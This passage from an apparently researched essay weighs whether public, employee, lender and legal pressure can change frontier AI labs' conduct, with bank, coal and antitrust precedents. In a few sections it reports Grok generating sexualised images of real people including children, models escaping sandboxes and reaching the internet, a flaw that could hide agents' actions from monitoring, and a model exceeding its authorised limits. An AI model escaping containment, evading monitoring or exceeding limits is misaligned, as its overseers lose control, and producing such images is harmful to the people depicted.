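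On this evidence, a weak model hurt sales more visibly than an intrusion into another company's computers did. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic nevertheless told investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and business, and warned of a backlash from customers, governments and employees. The research on other industries suggests that such a backlash would be most expensive after a failure that hurt customers.

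### Grok and the images of women

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of Musk's social network X asked Grok to alter photographs of women so that they appeared in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly, and some showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a sample to estimate that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children.

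Most of the victims had not asked Grok for anything. They could complain or leave X, but Grok's users were the people who wanted the images. The outcry was enormous, and xAI, Grok's developer and then a separate company, made two successive changes to what Grok could do.

| Date in January 2026 | Official action | What the companies changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 January | India demands action within 72 hours; Britain's regulator, Ofcom, demands an explanation; the European Commission orders X to keep documents | X promises to act against illegal content, but the tool remains available |
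| 9 January | British ministers threaten further action | X limits Grok's image tool in public replies to paying users |
| 10 to 12 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok; Ofcom opens a formal investigation | No comparable new restriction |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation | X stops the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothes, and restricts such images where they are illegal |

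Public criticism produced little beyond statements in the few days before regulators became involved. Musk answered some of the early complaints with jokes. Regulators were already involved when X introduced the restriction on 9 January, so it cannot be attributed to criticism alone. Even after the restriction, users could still make such images on Grok's separate app and website.

The stronger change came after two countries had blocked the service and Ofcom, which can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, had opened a formal case. Part of the change applied only in places where the images were illegal, a limit that a company worried mainly about offending people would have had little reason to choose. In early February, after the change, Reuters journalists could still get Grok to produce sexualised images of people.

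Investors and business partners mostly stayed. On 6 January xAI announced it had raised $20 billion, more than its $15 billion target. The investors had probably negotiated their terms before the outcry, so the fundraising is weak evidence that they did not care. On 12 January Hegseth said the Pentagon would put Grok on its networks. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but both apps stayed. Apple had changed Parler's conduct in 2021 by keeping its app out of the store, so it could probably have done more than any newspaper to change Grok.

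### When ChatGPT users did leave

Customers reacted much more strongly to OpenAI's agreement to supply the Pentagon. OpenAI announced it on 27 February 2026, hours after the government turned against Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The data company Sensor Tower estimated that removals of the ChatGPT app in the United States almost quadrupled the next day. Claude rose to the top of Apple's free app chart. Within days, Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the announcement, and the company added wording to the agreement against deliberate surveillance of Americans.

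OpenAI kept the contract, and outsiders can't tell whether the new wording affected what the military did. But OpenAI changed the terms quickly, without any threat from a regulator. Many ChatGPT users are Americans whom such surveillance might affect, so the people objecting were customers with something at stake. They also had an obvious alternative in Anthropic, which had just refused to do what they feared OpenAI would do.

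After the summer's break-ins, customers could not find a supplier with a clean record by switching between OpenAI and Anthropic. A business that left OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident would have found that Anthropic had four incidents of its own.

### The pauses of August and September

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. This was a real change in conduct, and it followed weeks of bad publicity, so reputation may have played a part. But OpenAI had other reasons to pause. Another escape could have led to lawsuits from the organisations its agents entered, and federal officials were taking an interest in the large labs.

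OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company then had teams of its own agents try to break out of their closed environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software OpenAI used, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the faults and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

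OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes new offline environments for training and testing. It also explains that models in development may not have finished their safety training. This makes containment more important during training than after release, and gives OpenAI a practical reason to stop when it fails.

The September pause ended when the repairs were done, so it looks more like a safety judgement than an attempt to calm the public. But OpenAI itself decided when the repairs were good enough. In October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported further weaknesses from an earlier review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times noted that the two organisations had not verified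 this.

A better test of OpenAI's motives would be how it reacted to a serious incident that nobody outside the company knew about. OpenAI carried on after the unauthorised traffic in May, which got no publicity, but its engineers did not yet understand what they had seen. Their inaction therefore does not show that OpenAI stops only when outsiders are watching.

Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in August. It had searched its records only after OpenAI disclosed its own break-in, and the search turned up problems it had missed. Fear of looking worse than OpenAI may have contributed to the search. The planned share sale may have too, since a company about to publish a prospectus has a legal reason to find its undisclosed incidents before investors do. OpenAI's findings may also have alarmed Anthropic's researchers.

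In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Holding back a flagship model is expensive, so this is stronger evidence of caution than a short pause in training. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back. Customers would have run the model inside their own businesses and been the first to suffer if it exceeded its instructions, and the research on other industries suggests that harming customers in this way could have lost OpenAI far more business than harming outsiders.

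OpenAI could afford both decisions, since it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. It might find a similar decision harder now. Its annualised figure is almost 20 per cent below its outlook, which implies a shortfall of about $12 billion a year. According to Hindustan Times, investors have become more worried about OpenAI's finances, and the company recently reduced the size of its latest funding round and its target valuation. None of these investors is reported to have objected to the break-ins. Investors who want faster growth before the planned listing could push OpenAI to release its next model sooner.

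In September the heads of several labs also said publicly that they supported a slower pace. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted the part of the proposal that would not put them behind their competitors, promising to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, but neither promised to slow down alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues explain that a company that pauses while others continue could lose its place at the frontier and leave the world no safer.

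### What happened to voluntary promises

A public promise should make reputational pressure easier to apply, because critics can compare what a company does with what it said. This works only if breaking or withdrawing the promise harms the company.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the promises they had made to the Biden administration. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. The study could count only what companies had made public, so a company with excellent but undisclosed security would also have scored badly. Still, if customers or investors had demanded proof that companies were keeping their promises, more companies would probably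 have published it.

Some promises were expensive enough to test a company's commitment. In July 2023, OpenAI promised one-fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team researching how to control AI much more capable than humans. It disbanded the team less than a year later, after both of the team's leaders resigned. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team never received the promised share. OpenAI drew considerable criticism but did not visibly lose customers.

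Anthropic openly withdrew its most demanding promise. Until February 2026, its safety policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that stopping while less careful companies continued might not make anyone safer.

The withdrawal had no obvious commercial cost. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the following quarter, though demand for its products was already rising fast, so the growth is weak evidence of what customers thought of the change. But the pledge had mainly protected the public from a dangerous model, and a company that uses Claude to write software could easily regard it as irrelevant to the service.

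Nine months later Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for other labs to do the same. thezvi had read its prospectus as implying that it would not slow down alone. Its conduct was therefore more cautious than its promises suggested, while OpenAI had done less than it promised its safety team. People who want to influence a lab can learn little from the wording of its policy without also knowing what it does when following the policy would hurt the lab.

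### Conditions that protected companies from criticism

The fact that outsiders bore the harm explains only part of the weak response to the break-ins and to Grok. Demand for AI was also growing so fast that labs could replace customers who left. If a lab has enough computing power to serve only 90 of every 100 customers who want its service, it loses no revenue when ten leave in protest, because others are waiting. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it was in this position. A boycott might therefore only shorten the queue for Claude, although it would badly hurt a company with spare capacity, such as an airline with empty seats.

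The specificity of critics' demands also mattered. Anyone with an account could check whether X had met the demand to stop Grok from undressing real people. A demand for a slower pace does not specify which training runs a lab should delay or for how long, so a lab can sincerely agree with it and continue as before, or describe an ordinary delay as a response.

Critics could also do little to threaten the people in charge. Musk controlled xAI, and Anthropic's founders hold most of the votes on general matters. Directors of an ordinary listed company might replace a chief executive who had become an embarrassment, but a controlling founder can accept the damage and stay. Concentrated control also protects a founder who wants to be careful, as Anthropic's November delay showed, so it weakens outside pressure both for and against caution.

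Reputational pressure can also give a lab a reason to hide problems. The public often learns about an AI incident because the lab discloses it, and the lab might expect to lose business by doing so. The 2026 break-ins had little commercial effect, which may have helped by giving labs less reason to conceal the next incident. Campaigners who want to make labs safer should penalize those that conceal incidents or fail to fix the cause, and be more lenient with those that disclose promptly.

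### Why employees may have more influence

Employees can see what a lab does, and the lab needs their work. A researcher who feels responsible for the harm a model causes can quit, even if it harms only people who do no business with the lab. When a lab is short of computing power, an experienced researcher is harder to replace than a customer, because other customers are already waiting.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and took in more than $6.6 million of revenue per employee over the previous year. If 5 per cent left over a safety dispute, the lab would lose 265 people, equivalent to about $1.7 billion of yearly revenue at that average. Revenue would not fall by that much at once, because customers would keep using the existing models. But the loss could be much greater if those who left were the researchers preparing the next model.

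In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days. This is the clearest case of staff pressure at a frontier lab, because the demand was specific, almost all employees signed and they had other jobs available. However, they were not asking for more caution, and a planned share sale gave many of them a financial interest in the outcome.

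Employees also won a smaller change in May 2024. Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Within days Altman apologised, and OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements. The company could easily meet this demand, and anyone considering a job there had a reason to care whether it did.

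Google's dispute with its employees over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, was closer to a dispute over safety. In 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter against the work and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. Other companies took over the work, so the protest did not stop the Pentagon from buying it. It did change Google's conduct for several years, until the company withdrew the promise in February 2025.

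The protests at Microsoft over its work with Israel's military also brought only partial results, and only after journalists had found specific evidence. Staff pressure seems to work best when many employees are prepared to act and know exactly what they want, or when someone else can turn their concern into a clear allegation.

AI lab employees have also written a letter asking for a slower pace of development. Several chief executives said in September that they wanted this too, so a later slowdown would be poor evidence that the letter had caused it. A letter does a lab no harm unless its signers are prepared to refuse work or leave.

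Individual resignations have drawn attention but have not obviously changed conduct. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the labs of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its safety methods for weaknesses, stayed. He put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and said that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. Days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. The timing is consistent with pressure from staff, but the essay may have been in preparation for much longer.

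Employees who leave lose much of their influence over the lab, and if the most worried people go first, those who remain may be less willing to object. Many employees also own shares that would lose value if the lab fell behind. A group that stayed and refused to work on a particular model until outside testers had examined it might achieve more than the same people resigning one at a time. The lab would know how to get them back to work, and otherwise it would have to find replacements who understood the model and did not share the objection.

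## Joint withdrawal by banks and insurers, and its legal limits

A lab can ignore one supplier's refusal if another will take its place, so suppliers might try refusing together. In the earlier hypothetical example, a provider of half a lab's computing power could cost the lab $3 billion by leaving. The lab would accept $300 million of safety tests if it thought the provider's departure more than 10 per cent likely. If all its providers made the same threat and replacing them would take a year, the loss would rise to $12 billion, and the lab would accept the tests if it thought a joint cut-off more than 2.5 per cent likely.

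Suppliers that withdraw together still each give up their own profit from the lab, and the last company willing to serve it could charge a very high price. A joint refusal therefore needs something to keep suppliers from abandoning it. The US government drove the banks' withdrawal from Iran, while banks and insurers that restricted coal relied mostly on their own policies and on voluntary alliances.

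### How the US Treasury got banks to leave Iran

In 2006, American law already barred US companies from most business with Iran, but a bank in Zurich or London could often deal with Iranian customers without breaking its own country's laws. Stuart Levey, the Treasury official in charge of fighting terrorist finance, wanted to persuade such banks to stop. He proposed this to Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice in February 2006, according to a New York Times account quoted in Powerbase's *Stuart A. Levey*.

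He had seen something similar work against North Korea. After the Treasury accused one small bank in Macau of handling illicit North Korean money, banks elsewhere began to drop North Korean customers. He told reporters that the private sector had "greatly amplified the formal legal effect" of that action (Washington Times, 2007).

The Iran campaign also began with a formal measure. In September 2006 the Treasury cut off Iran's Bank Saderat from the US financial system, accusing it of moving money to terrorist groups. Officials then visited foreign banks, shared information about how Iran disguised its payments, and argued that no bank could be sure what it was financing. Levey (2007) told a Senate committee that by March 2007 they had met more than 40 banks. The New York Sun's *Iran Feels Pinch as Major Banks Curtail Business* reported that US officials later counted more than 40 large banks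 and financial institutions that had ended or reduced their Iranian business. It also reported that Iran was finding it much harder to finance oil projects and pay for imports.

Levey also told the Senate that once some companies cut their ties with Iran, staying became a greater reputational risk for the others, so they often followed. This is the opposite of substitution, because each exit drew more attention to the banks that stayed.

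That attention was frightening largely because it came from US officials. GlobalCapital's *The big squeeze* reported that they had warned bank executives of possible lawsuits against their American operations and staff. Several bankers said privately that threatening calls from the Treasury had convinced their firms to leave. No major bank admitted this publicly, and they blamed higher administrative costs or political risk instead. Levey publicly warned those who dealt with high-risk customers that "they may be next", in remarks quoted by the Washington Institute.

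A bank could heed such a warning on financial grounds alone. Suppose it earned $20 million a year from Iran and $1 billion from the United States. If staying in Iran created more than a 2 per cent chance each year of losing a year's American profit, it would do better to leave. The danger was real, since the Dutch bank ABN AMRO had paid $80 million in penalties in December 2005 over transactions involving Iran and Libya. Standard Chartered, which had reduced its Iranian business during the campaign, still paid $667 million in 2012 over earlier dealings with Iran and other countries under sanctions.

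Persuasion probably had some effect of its own. Officials gave banks information they lacked, and many banks went further than the law required. But the size of the effect is unknown, because nobody has found a comparable group of banks that heard the same arguments and had no American business to lose. The Weekly Standard's *Former Top Treasury Official* reported Levey as saying that large banks were still avoiding Iran after the 2015 nuclear deal lifted some sanctions. Lasting reputational damage could explain this, but so could the remaining American restrictions on dollar payments and the enormous fines that banks had by then seen competitors pay.

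The withdrawals hurt Iran, but it went on enriching uranium for years. It agreed to limit its nuclear programme only after much harsher formal measures, including a 2010 American law that threatened foreign banks directly and a European oil embargo in 2012. In *Financial Sanctions*, Levitt lists the reputational campaign as an informal addition to sanctions and concludes that banking measures alone would not solve the problem. Private campaigners who want banks to leave an AI lab could meet with them and present evidence, as Levey did, but they could not threaten a bank's access to the dollar.

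### What happened when banks and insurers restricted coal

Coal is a better precedent for purely private pressure. From the mid-2010s, many banks announced they would stop or limit lending to companies that mine coal or burn it for electricity. Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, found that these policies substantially reduced the companies' financing and that other lenders replaced little of the money. Power plants were more likely to close if their owners had relied on banks with exit policies. Green and Vallee estimate that the policies cut emissions by a gigatonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, less than a tenth of what coal releases in a year.

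The effects of bank withdrawal are hard to measure because banks may abandon companies that are already failing. An early draft of *Can Finance Save the World?* (Green and Vallee, 2023) tries to avoid this problem by combining each company's existing bank relationships with the strictness and timing of those banks' later policies. Two similar coal companies could therefore face very different pressure because they happened to have borrowed from different banks. The comparison would still mislead if, say, the companies with strict banks were mostly in countries that were also tightening their climate laws.

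CleanTechnica's *Divestment From Coal Does Work!* (2023) describes a draft study of the years 2009 to 2021 and about 80 banks, whose coal policies affected more than half of all coal lending. No single bank's exit would have affected that much lending, and the banks did not need a contract with each other to have this effect. ECGI's *The Invisible Hand Bids Adieu to Coal* notes that coal companies did not replace the lost loans by selling shares.

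Some lenders filled gaps, particularly Chinese banks, which kept financing coal at home, and the world burned a record amount of coal in 2024. Jamet and Bousquet studied 111 banks in 31 countries and found that most exit strategies were only partial and that lending to coal remained high. Banks' strategies largely followed their home countries' energy policies, which suggests that governments deserve some of the credit for what looks like private pressure. These findings are consistent with Green and Vallee, because a partial policy can hurt the companies it covers while total lending stays large.

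Insurers also restricted cover for coal, but the evidence of an effect is weaker. Around 2020, coal companies and brokers reported steep rises in premiums. Insurers were then raising prices for many other businesses after heavy losses, so the coal restrictions may explain only part of the increase. Insurers without such restrictions kept selling cover to coal companies.

Dozens of banks and insurers publicly declined to support the Carmichael coal mine in Australia. In 2018 its owner, the Indian company Adani, announced that it would pay for a much smaller mine itself, and the first coal shipped at the end of 2021. The refusals probably helped to delay and shrink the mine, but Adani had enough money to build it without those banks and insurers.

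Coal was an unusually good target for a joint withdrawal of finance. Vallee (2024) points out that the industry needs a great deal of capital and gets most of it from banks, whose long relationships with borrowers make them hard to replace. Neoclouds need even more capital for their size, but many investors have been eager to enter their business. Coal was also declining in much of the world, so a new lender had less to gain from replacing an old one. A joint refusal to finance AI would have to hold while lenders expected the industry to grow very fast, and it would hardly affect the hyperscalers that can pay for construction out of income.

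### How the net-zero alliances lost their members

Banks, insurers and fund managers each set up an alliance whose members promised to cut the emissions they financed or insured to net zero by 2050. None of the three promises was still in force by the end of 2025.

The insurers' alliance broke up first. Munich Re, one of its founders, left in March 2023, citing the risk of antitrust claims. In May, 23 Republican state attorneys general wrote to members questioning whether the alliance was legal, and AXA, Allianz and others left within weeks. By the time it closed in April 2024, it had lost well over half of its roughly 30 members.

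The Net-Zero Banking Alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Singapore Law Watch reported that large banks began leaving in late 2024 because they feared antitrust lawsuits, and that more left after President Trump took office. The alliance loosened its requirements, but banks kept leaving. Its roughly 120 remaining members closed it in October 2025, according to Trellis' *Net Zero Banking Alliance folds, marking a new phase for climate finance* (2025).

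The fund managers' group suspended its work in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest investment manager, left (ESG Dive, 2025). In October it stopped requiring members to commit to the 2050 goal, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

No court had ruled that any of these alliances was illegal, but the threat of an antitrust case was enough to make members leave, partly because membership brought a company little profit and a case could cost it a lot of money. The clearest evidence for this is that the insurers left well before the 2024 election. The banks' reasons are harder to separate, because they faced legal threats but were also adjusting to a president who wanted more oil and gas, and some wanted to lend to those industries anyway.

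States also threatened to withhold their own business. A 2021 Texas law banned state bodies from contracting with companies that divest from fossil fuels, and the state kept BlackRock on a blacklist until 2025. *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) describes how the company won back the state's leaders while investing in data centres and the gas plants that power them. Texas had put the same kind of financial pressure on BlackRock that climate campaigners wanted BlackRock to put on coal companies. A bank or fund that joined an alliance against an AI lab would have to expect the same treatment from any state that wanted the lab's data centres.

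### Antitrust law and the case against BlackRock

US antitrust law lets a company choose its customers, but it restricts agreements between companies about whom to deal with. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing between competitors, as automatically illegal. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", asking whether the agreement harmed competition in practice, for instance by raising prices or reducing output.

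In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the three fund managers had used their shares in coal companies to reduce the supply of coal. By January 2025, 13 states were suing. The three managers together owned about 25 to 34 per cent of seven of the nine coal companies named, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025). The states claimed that the companies' output fell by 18 to 19 per cent between 2019 and 2022, while coal prices rose by 21 to 25 per cent.

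The judge let the main claims proceed in August 2025, at a stage when he had to assume that the states' allegations were true. He found no direct evidence of an agreement among the managers, because signing a public climate pledge is a commitment to the public and not necessarily to the other signatories. But he held that the circumstances made an agreement plausible, which he called "a close call". All three had joined the same initiative within weeks, made similar statements and then pressed the coal companies through votes or meetings. Their moral reason for acting counted against them, since it gave them a shared motive and a good purpose does not excuse a restraint under antitrust law.

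The judge refused to treat the alleged agreement as automatically illegal. Coal companies that agreed to cut output would clearly break the law, but this case involved investors pressing companies in another industry, which courts had no experience of judging. The states therefore have to prove real harm to competition. This may be difficult, because output may have fallen for other reasons. S&P Global's *Complex market factors glossed over in 11-state suit against coal investors* (2025) attributes the fall to broader economic and logistical forces. The fund managers also argued that 2019 was a misleading starting point because the pandemic had cut demand in 2020, after which output rose.

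Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million, without admitting that it had broken the law. That is a small amount for a company of its size, and its promises for the next five years matter more. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc.*, Vanguard will not urge companies to cut carbon emissions, or sell or threaten to sell shares to get a company to act. It also agreed to leave PRI, the investor network whose database records the AI proposals at Alphabet. A fund that accepted the same terms could not threaten to sell an AI lab's shares to get the lab to allow outside tests.

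BlackRock and State Street kept fighting the case, and in November the judge narrowed it but kept claims that Iowa and Nebraska had brought on behalf of electricity buyers there (Jarvis, 2026, *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*). The central question, whether investors broke the law by pressing an industry to produce less, is still undecided.

### An agreement to refuse an AI lab

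If several cloud providers, banks and insurers signed a pledge not to serve any frontier lab that refuses outside safety tests, the cloud providers would face the greatest legal risk. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX compete with each other to sell computing power, and they also develop models that compete with the lab's. The Supreme Court has been particularly hostile to competitors who jointly deny a rival something it needs. If the largest providers left a lab with no realistic source of chips, a court might find the pledge illegal without weighing its benefits.

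A pledge among banks alone would have a better chance under the rule of reason, because banks do not compete with AI labs. But banks compete with each other to lend, so their agreement would still be a joint refusal and not just pressure from outside the industry. Insurers have a special exemption from antitrust law, but it does not cover boycotts. Including all three kinds of company in one pledge would not protect any of them, and it could help a lab prove that it had nowhere else to go.

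The signatories would defend the pledge on safety grounds, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves and argued that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that they could not justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. A pledge based on the argument that labs are racing too fast would conflict directly with this ruling. Outside tests would be easier to defend, on the ground that they help competition by giving customers reliable information about competing models.

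The legal risk would also depend on what is demanded. Tests that cost a lab $300 million and delay a model by a month might have little effect on what customers can buy. A pledge to withhold chips until the lab trained smaller models would look much more like the coal agreement the states allege, because its purpose would be to reduce output.

Even a small chance of losing in court could keep companies from signing. A company that wins a private antitrust case in the US can recover three times its loss, so a lab that lost $3 billion could claim $9 billion. Each signatory could be liable for the whole amount, with no right under federal law to make the others pay a share. A bank with a 5 per cent chance of losing would face an expected cost of up to $450 million, far more than it would earn from most loans.

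### When officials press the intermediaries

The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from punishing people for their speech. It does not apply to private companies, so banks and cloud providers would not violate it by writing their own pledge to refuse service. There might be a violation if officials organised or encouraged the refusal.

The leading case concerns the National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns for gun rights. In 2018, after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, New York's financial regulator asked insurers and banks to consider the reputational risk of dealing with the NRA and similar groups. The regulator's head, Maria Vullo, was also investigating the NRA's insurance policies for its members, some of which broke state law. The NRA alleged that she met executives from Lloyd's of London and offered to overlook other violations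 if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's then told its underwriters to end all insurance connected with the NRA, according to Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog's *Gun-speech case fails on qualified immunity* (2025).

In May 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously let the NRA's claim proceed. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not threaten them in order to punish or suppress the group's speech. Courts ask whether a reasonable listener would have heard a threat in the circumstances, considering the official's words and tone, the official's power over the listener, whether the listener understood the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing. Vullo could investigate and fine the insurers, so a suggestion from her was hard to ignore.

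The NRA still lost its claim against Vullo. The Supreme Court had left open whether she had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages if the law was not clearly established when they acted (Second Circuit, *NRA v. Vullo*, 2025). The Second Circuit decided in July 2025 that she did. It cited the "markedly attenuated link" between enforcing the law against an insurer and restricting the NRA's speech (Mealey's, *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program*, 2025). In February 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again (SCOTUSblog, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*). The rule against coercion still applies, and an official who did the same thing today would find it harder to claim that the law was unclear.

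Suppose New York's regulator told insurers they should stop covering a lab until it accepted outside safety tests. The lab would first have to show that the regulator was punishing speech. Refusing a test is not obviously speech, although the lab might argue that the tests would force it to change what its models say. It would have a much stronger case if the regulator had acted just after the lab campaigned against a safety law. Anthropic succeeded with a related retaliation argument in one of its two cases over the Pentagon's action. Officials could reduce the legal risk by publishing evidence about the danger and letting insurers decide for themselves.

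Vullo's guidance relied on the same idea of reputational risk that Levey had used with foreign banks. Nobody could bring a First Amendment challenge to Levey's campaign on Iran's behalf, because a foreign government cannot claim First Amendment rights. An American AI lab can claim them, so a campaign that used Levey's methods against a lab would be much easier to fight in court.

### Reputation risk leaves bank supervision

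For about 30 years, US bank examiners could criticise a bank for taking on "reputation risk", the danger that public disapproval of a customer or activity would harm the bank. From 1995, examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, assessed it as one of nine kinds of risk. Campaigners could therefore warn a bank that its regulator might ask about an unpopular customer.

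In June 2025 the Federal Reserve announced that its examiners would stop considering reputation risk. In August President Trump signed an executive order against refusing bank services on political or religious grounds, a practice its critics call debanking. The Comptroller and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) then wrote the change into a binding rule, which took effect on 9 June 2026. According to Goodwin's *FDIC and OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use of Reputation Risk* (2026), the rule defines reputation risk as the danger that people will think worse of a bank for reasons not clearly and directly linked to its finances or operations.

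Under the rule, the two agencies may not criticise a bank over reputation risk. They may not encourage it to drop a customer because of the customer's political views or protected speech, or solely because the customer's business is lawful but politically unpopular. The FDIC (2026) says the agencies made the rule because examiners could not predict how the public would react to a bank's decisions, and because some had let their personal views affect their judgement. The Comptroller's own analysis found that, once examiners had taken ordinary financial weaknesses into account, its reputation risk ratings did not help forecast which banks would fail.

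This finding is compatible with the large reputational penalties described earlier, because a bank can lose much of its market value without failing, and examiners care mainly about failure.

By April 2026 the Federal Reserve had proposed a similar rule but not finalized it, according to Winthrop. Cooley's *Agencies Strip Reputation Risk From Interagency Supervisory Guidance* reports that regulators have also removed references to reputation from their joint guidance.

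The rule binds only the agencies, so a bank may still refuse to lend to a lab that rejects safety tests. Manatt's *Regulatory Prohibition on the Use of "Reputation Risk"* notes that the agencies added a clarification after commenters worried that the rule might interfere with how banks manage their own risks. But the Comptroller has already criticised the largest banks for restricting lawful industries, so a bank that signed the imagined pledge could expect questions. Its case would be stronger if it could show, as in the earlier loan example, that an accident might stop the lab paying its bills and that the tests made this less likely. Simply calling the lab irresponsible would sound like the reasoning that the agencies are trying to stop.

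Some states regulate the banks' own decisions. A 2023 Florida law forbids financial institutions from refusing service because of political opinions and requires them to judge customers by quantitative, impartial risk standards. A bank there would need a written method for estimating the danger from an untested model, and no well-established method exists. Neither the federal rule nor the Florida law covers cloud companies that refuse to rent out chips.

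### What companies can still do

American companies can put a good deal of pressure on a lab without agreeing with each other to refuse it business. The table shows the likely position under antitrust law, though a court would look closely at the facts.

| Action | Likely position in the US |
|---|---|
| One bank requires outside tests for all its AI loans | Lawful |
| Other banks adopt similar rules after reading about the first | Lawful if each decides alone |
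| The lenders to one large loan agree on a safety condition for that loan | Probably lawful |
| An independent body publishes a testing standard that anyone may use or ignore | Lawful |
| Companies lobby Congress together to make tests compulsory | Lawful |
| Banks promise each other to refuse untested labs | Risky |
| Competing cloud providers agree to cut off a lab | Probably illegal |

The second row describes the closest lawful substitute for a joint withdrawal. Each bank should have its own reason for the rule, record that reason before acting, and avoid discussing its plans with the others. It should also not announce that it will refuse the lab if its competitors do, because regulators may treat this as an invitation to agree. The coal ruling shows that similar conduct can become evidence of a conspiracy if the companies also join the same initiative, promise the same result and act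 within weeks of each other.

When banks decide independently, a company dropped by one may find another, since no bank is bound to follow the first. But Levey's account and the coal research both suggest that withdrawals can spread, or at least accumulate, without a contract. A bank reluctant to withdraw first might follow once it could cite a competitor's policy. The pressure would be weaker than in Iran's case, because the remaining banks would have no government to fear.

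*Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988) is a strong legal precedent for published standards. The institute licensed manufacturers to put its mark on equipment that met its standards, and an appeals court allowed this because buyers could still choose equipment without the mark. The Texas judge contrasted that arrangement with the climate initiatives, whose members had promised to take action. A body that tested AI models could similarly publish the results and let each bank, insurer and cloud company decide how to respond.

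Companies that benefit from a standard should not control it. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel producers packed a meeting of a standards body with new members to keep a competing plastic product out of an electrical code. The Supreme Court held that they could be liable. If Google and Microsoft dominated a committee that set safety tests for Anthropic's models, Anthropic could make a similar complaint.

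Lenders to a single project have more freedom than the table suggests, because they have to agree on the terms of a joint loan, and those terms could include a safety condition like those discussed earlier. The banks would create a new problem if they also agreed to impose that condition on all their other loans.

European law is somewhat more open to agreements with a public purpose. The EU bans agreements that restrict competition but exempts one if it brings benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than it needs to, and leaves enough competition. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines describe how competitors can safely adopt a sustainability standard. The competitors must let others join, leave outsiders free to ignore the standard, and avoid sharing sensitive information. The standard must also either leave prices roughly unchanged or cover no more than a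 fifth of the market. The Commission defines sustainability broadly enough to include human rights, so companies could argue that some AI safety standards qualify, but the guidelines do not mention this case.

The UK's competition authority published its own guidance on green agreements in the same year and offers to discuss proposals with companies before they act. The guidance is especially permissive on climate agreements, because companies may count the benefits to everyone in the country, not only to their customers. It covers only environmental agreements, so companies planning a pledge on AI safety could not rely on it.

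The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general models to evaluate them and test them for weaknesses. A European bank can therefore treat missing evaluations as a possible breach of the law, which is a much safer reason to refuse a loan than its own view of how a lab should behave. European bank supervisors still consider reputational risk. Neither the EU nor the UK has an equivalent of the First Amendment rule in the NRA case, although human rights law limits officials' power to restrict speech. A European bank that joined an agreement that cut off a lab in California could still be sued in the United States.
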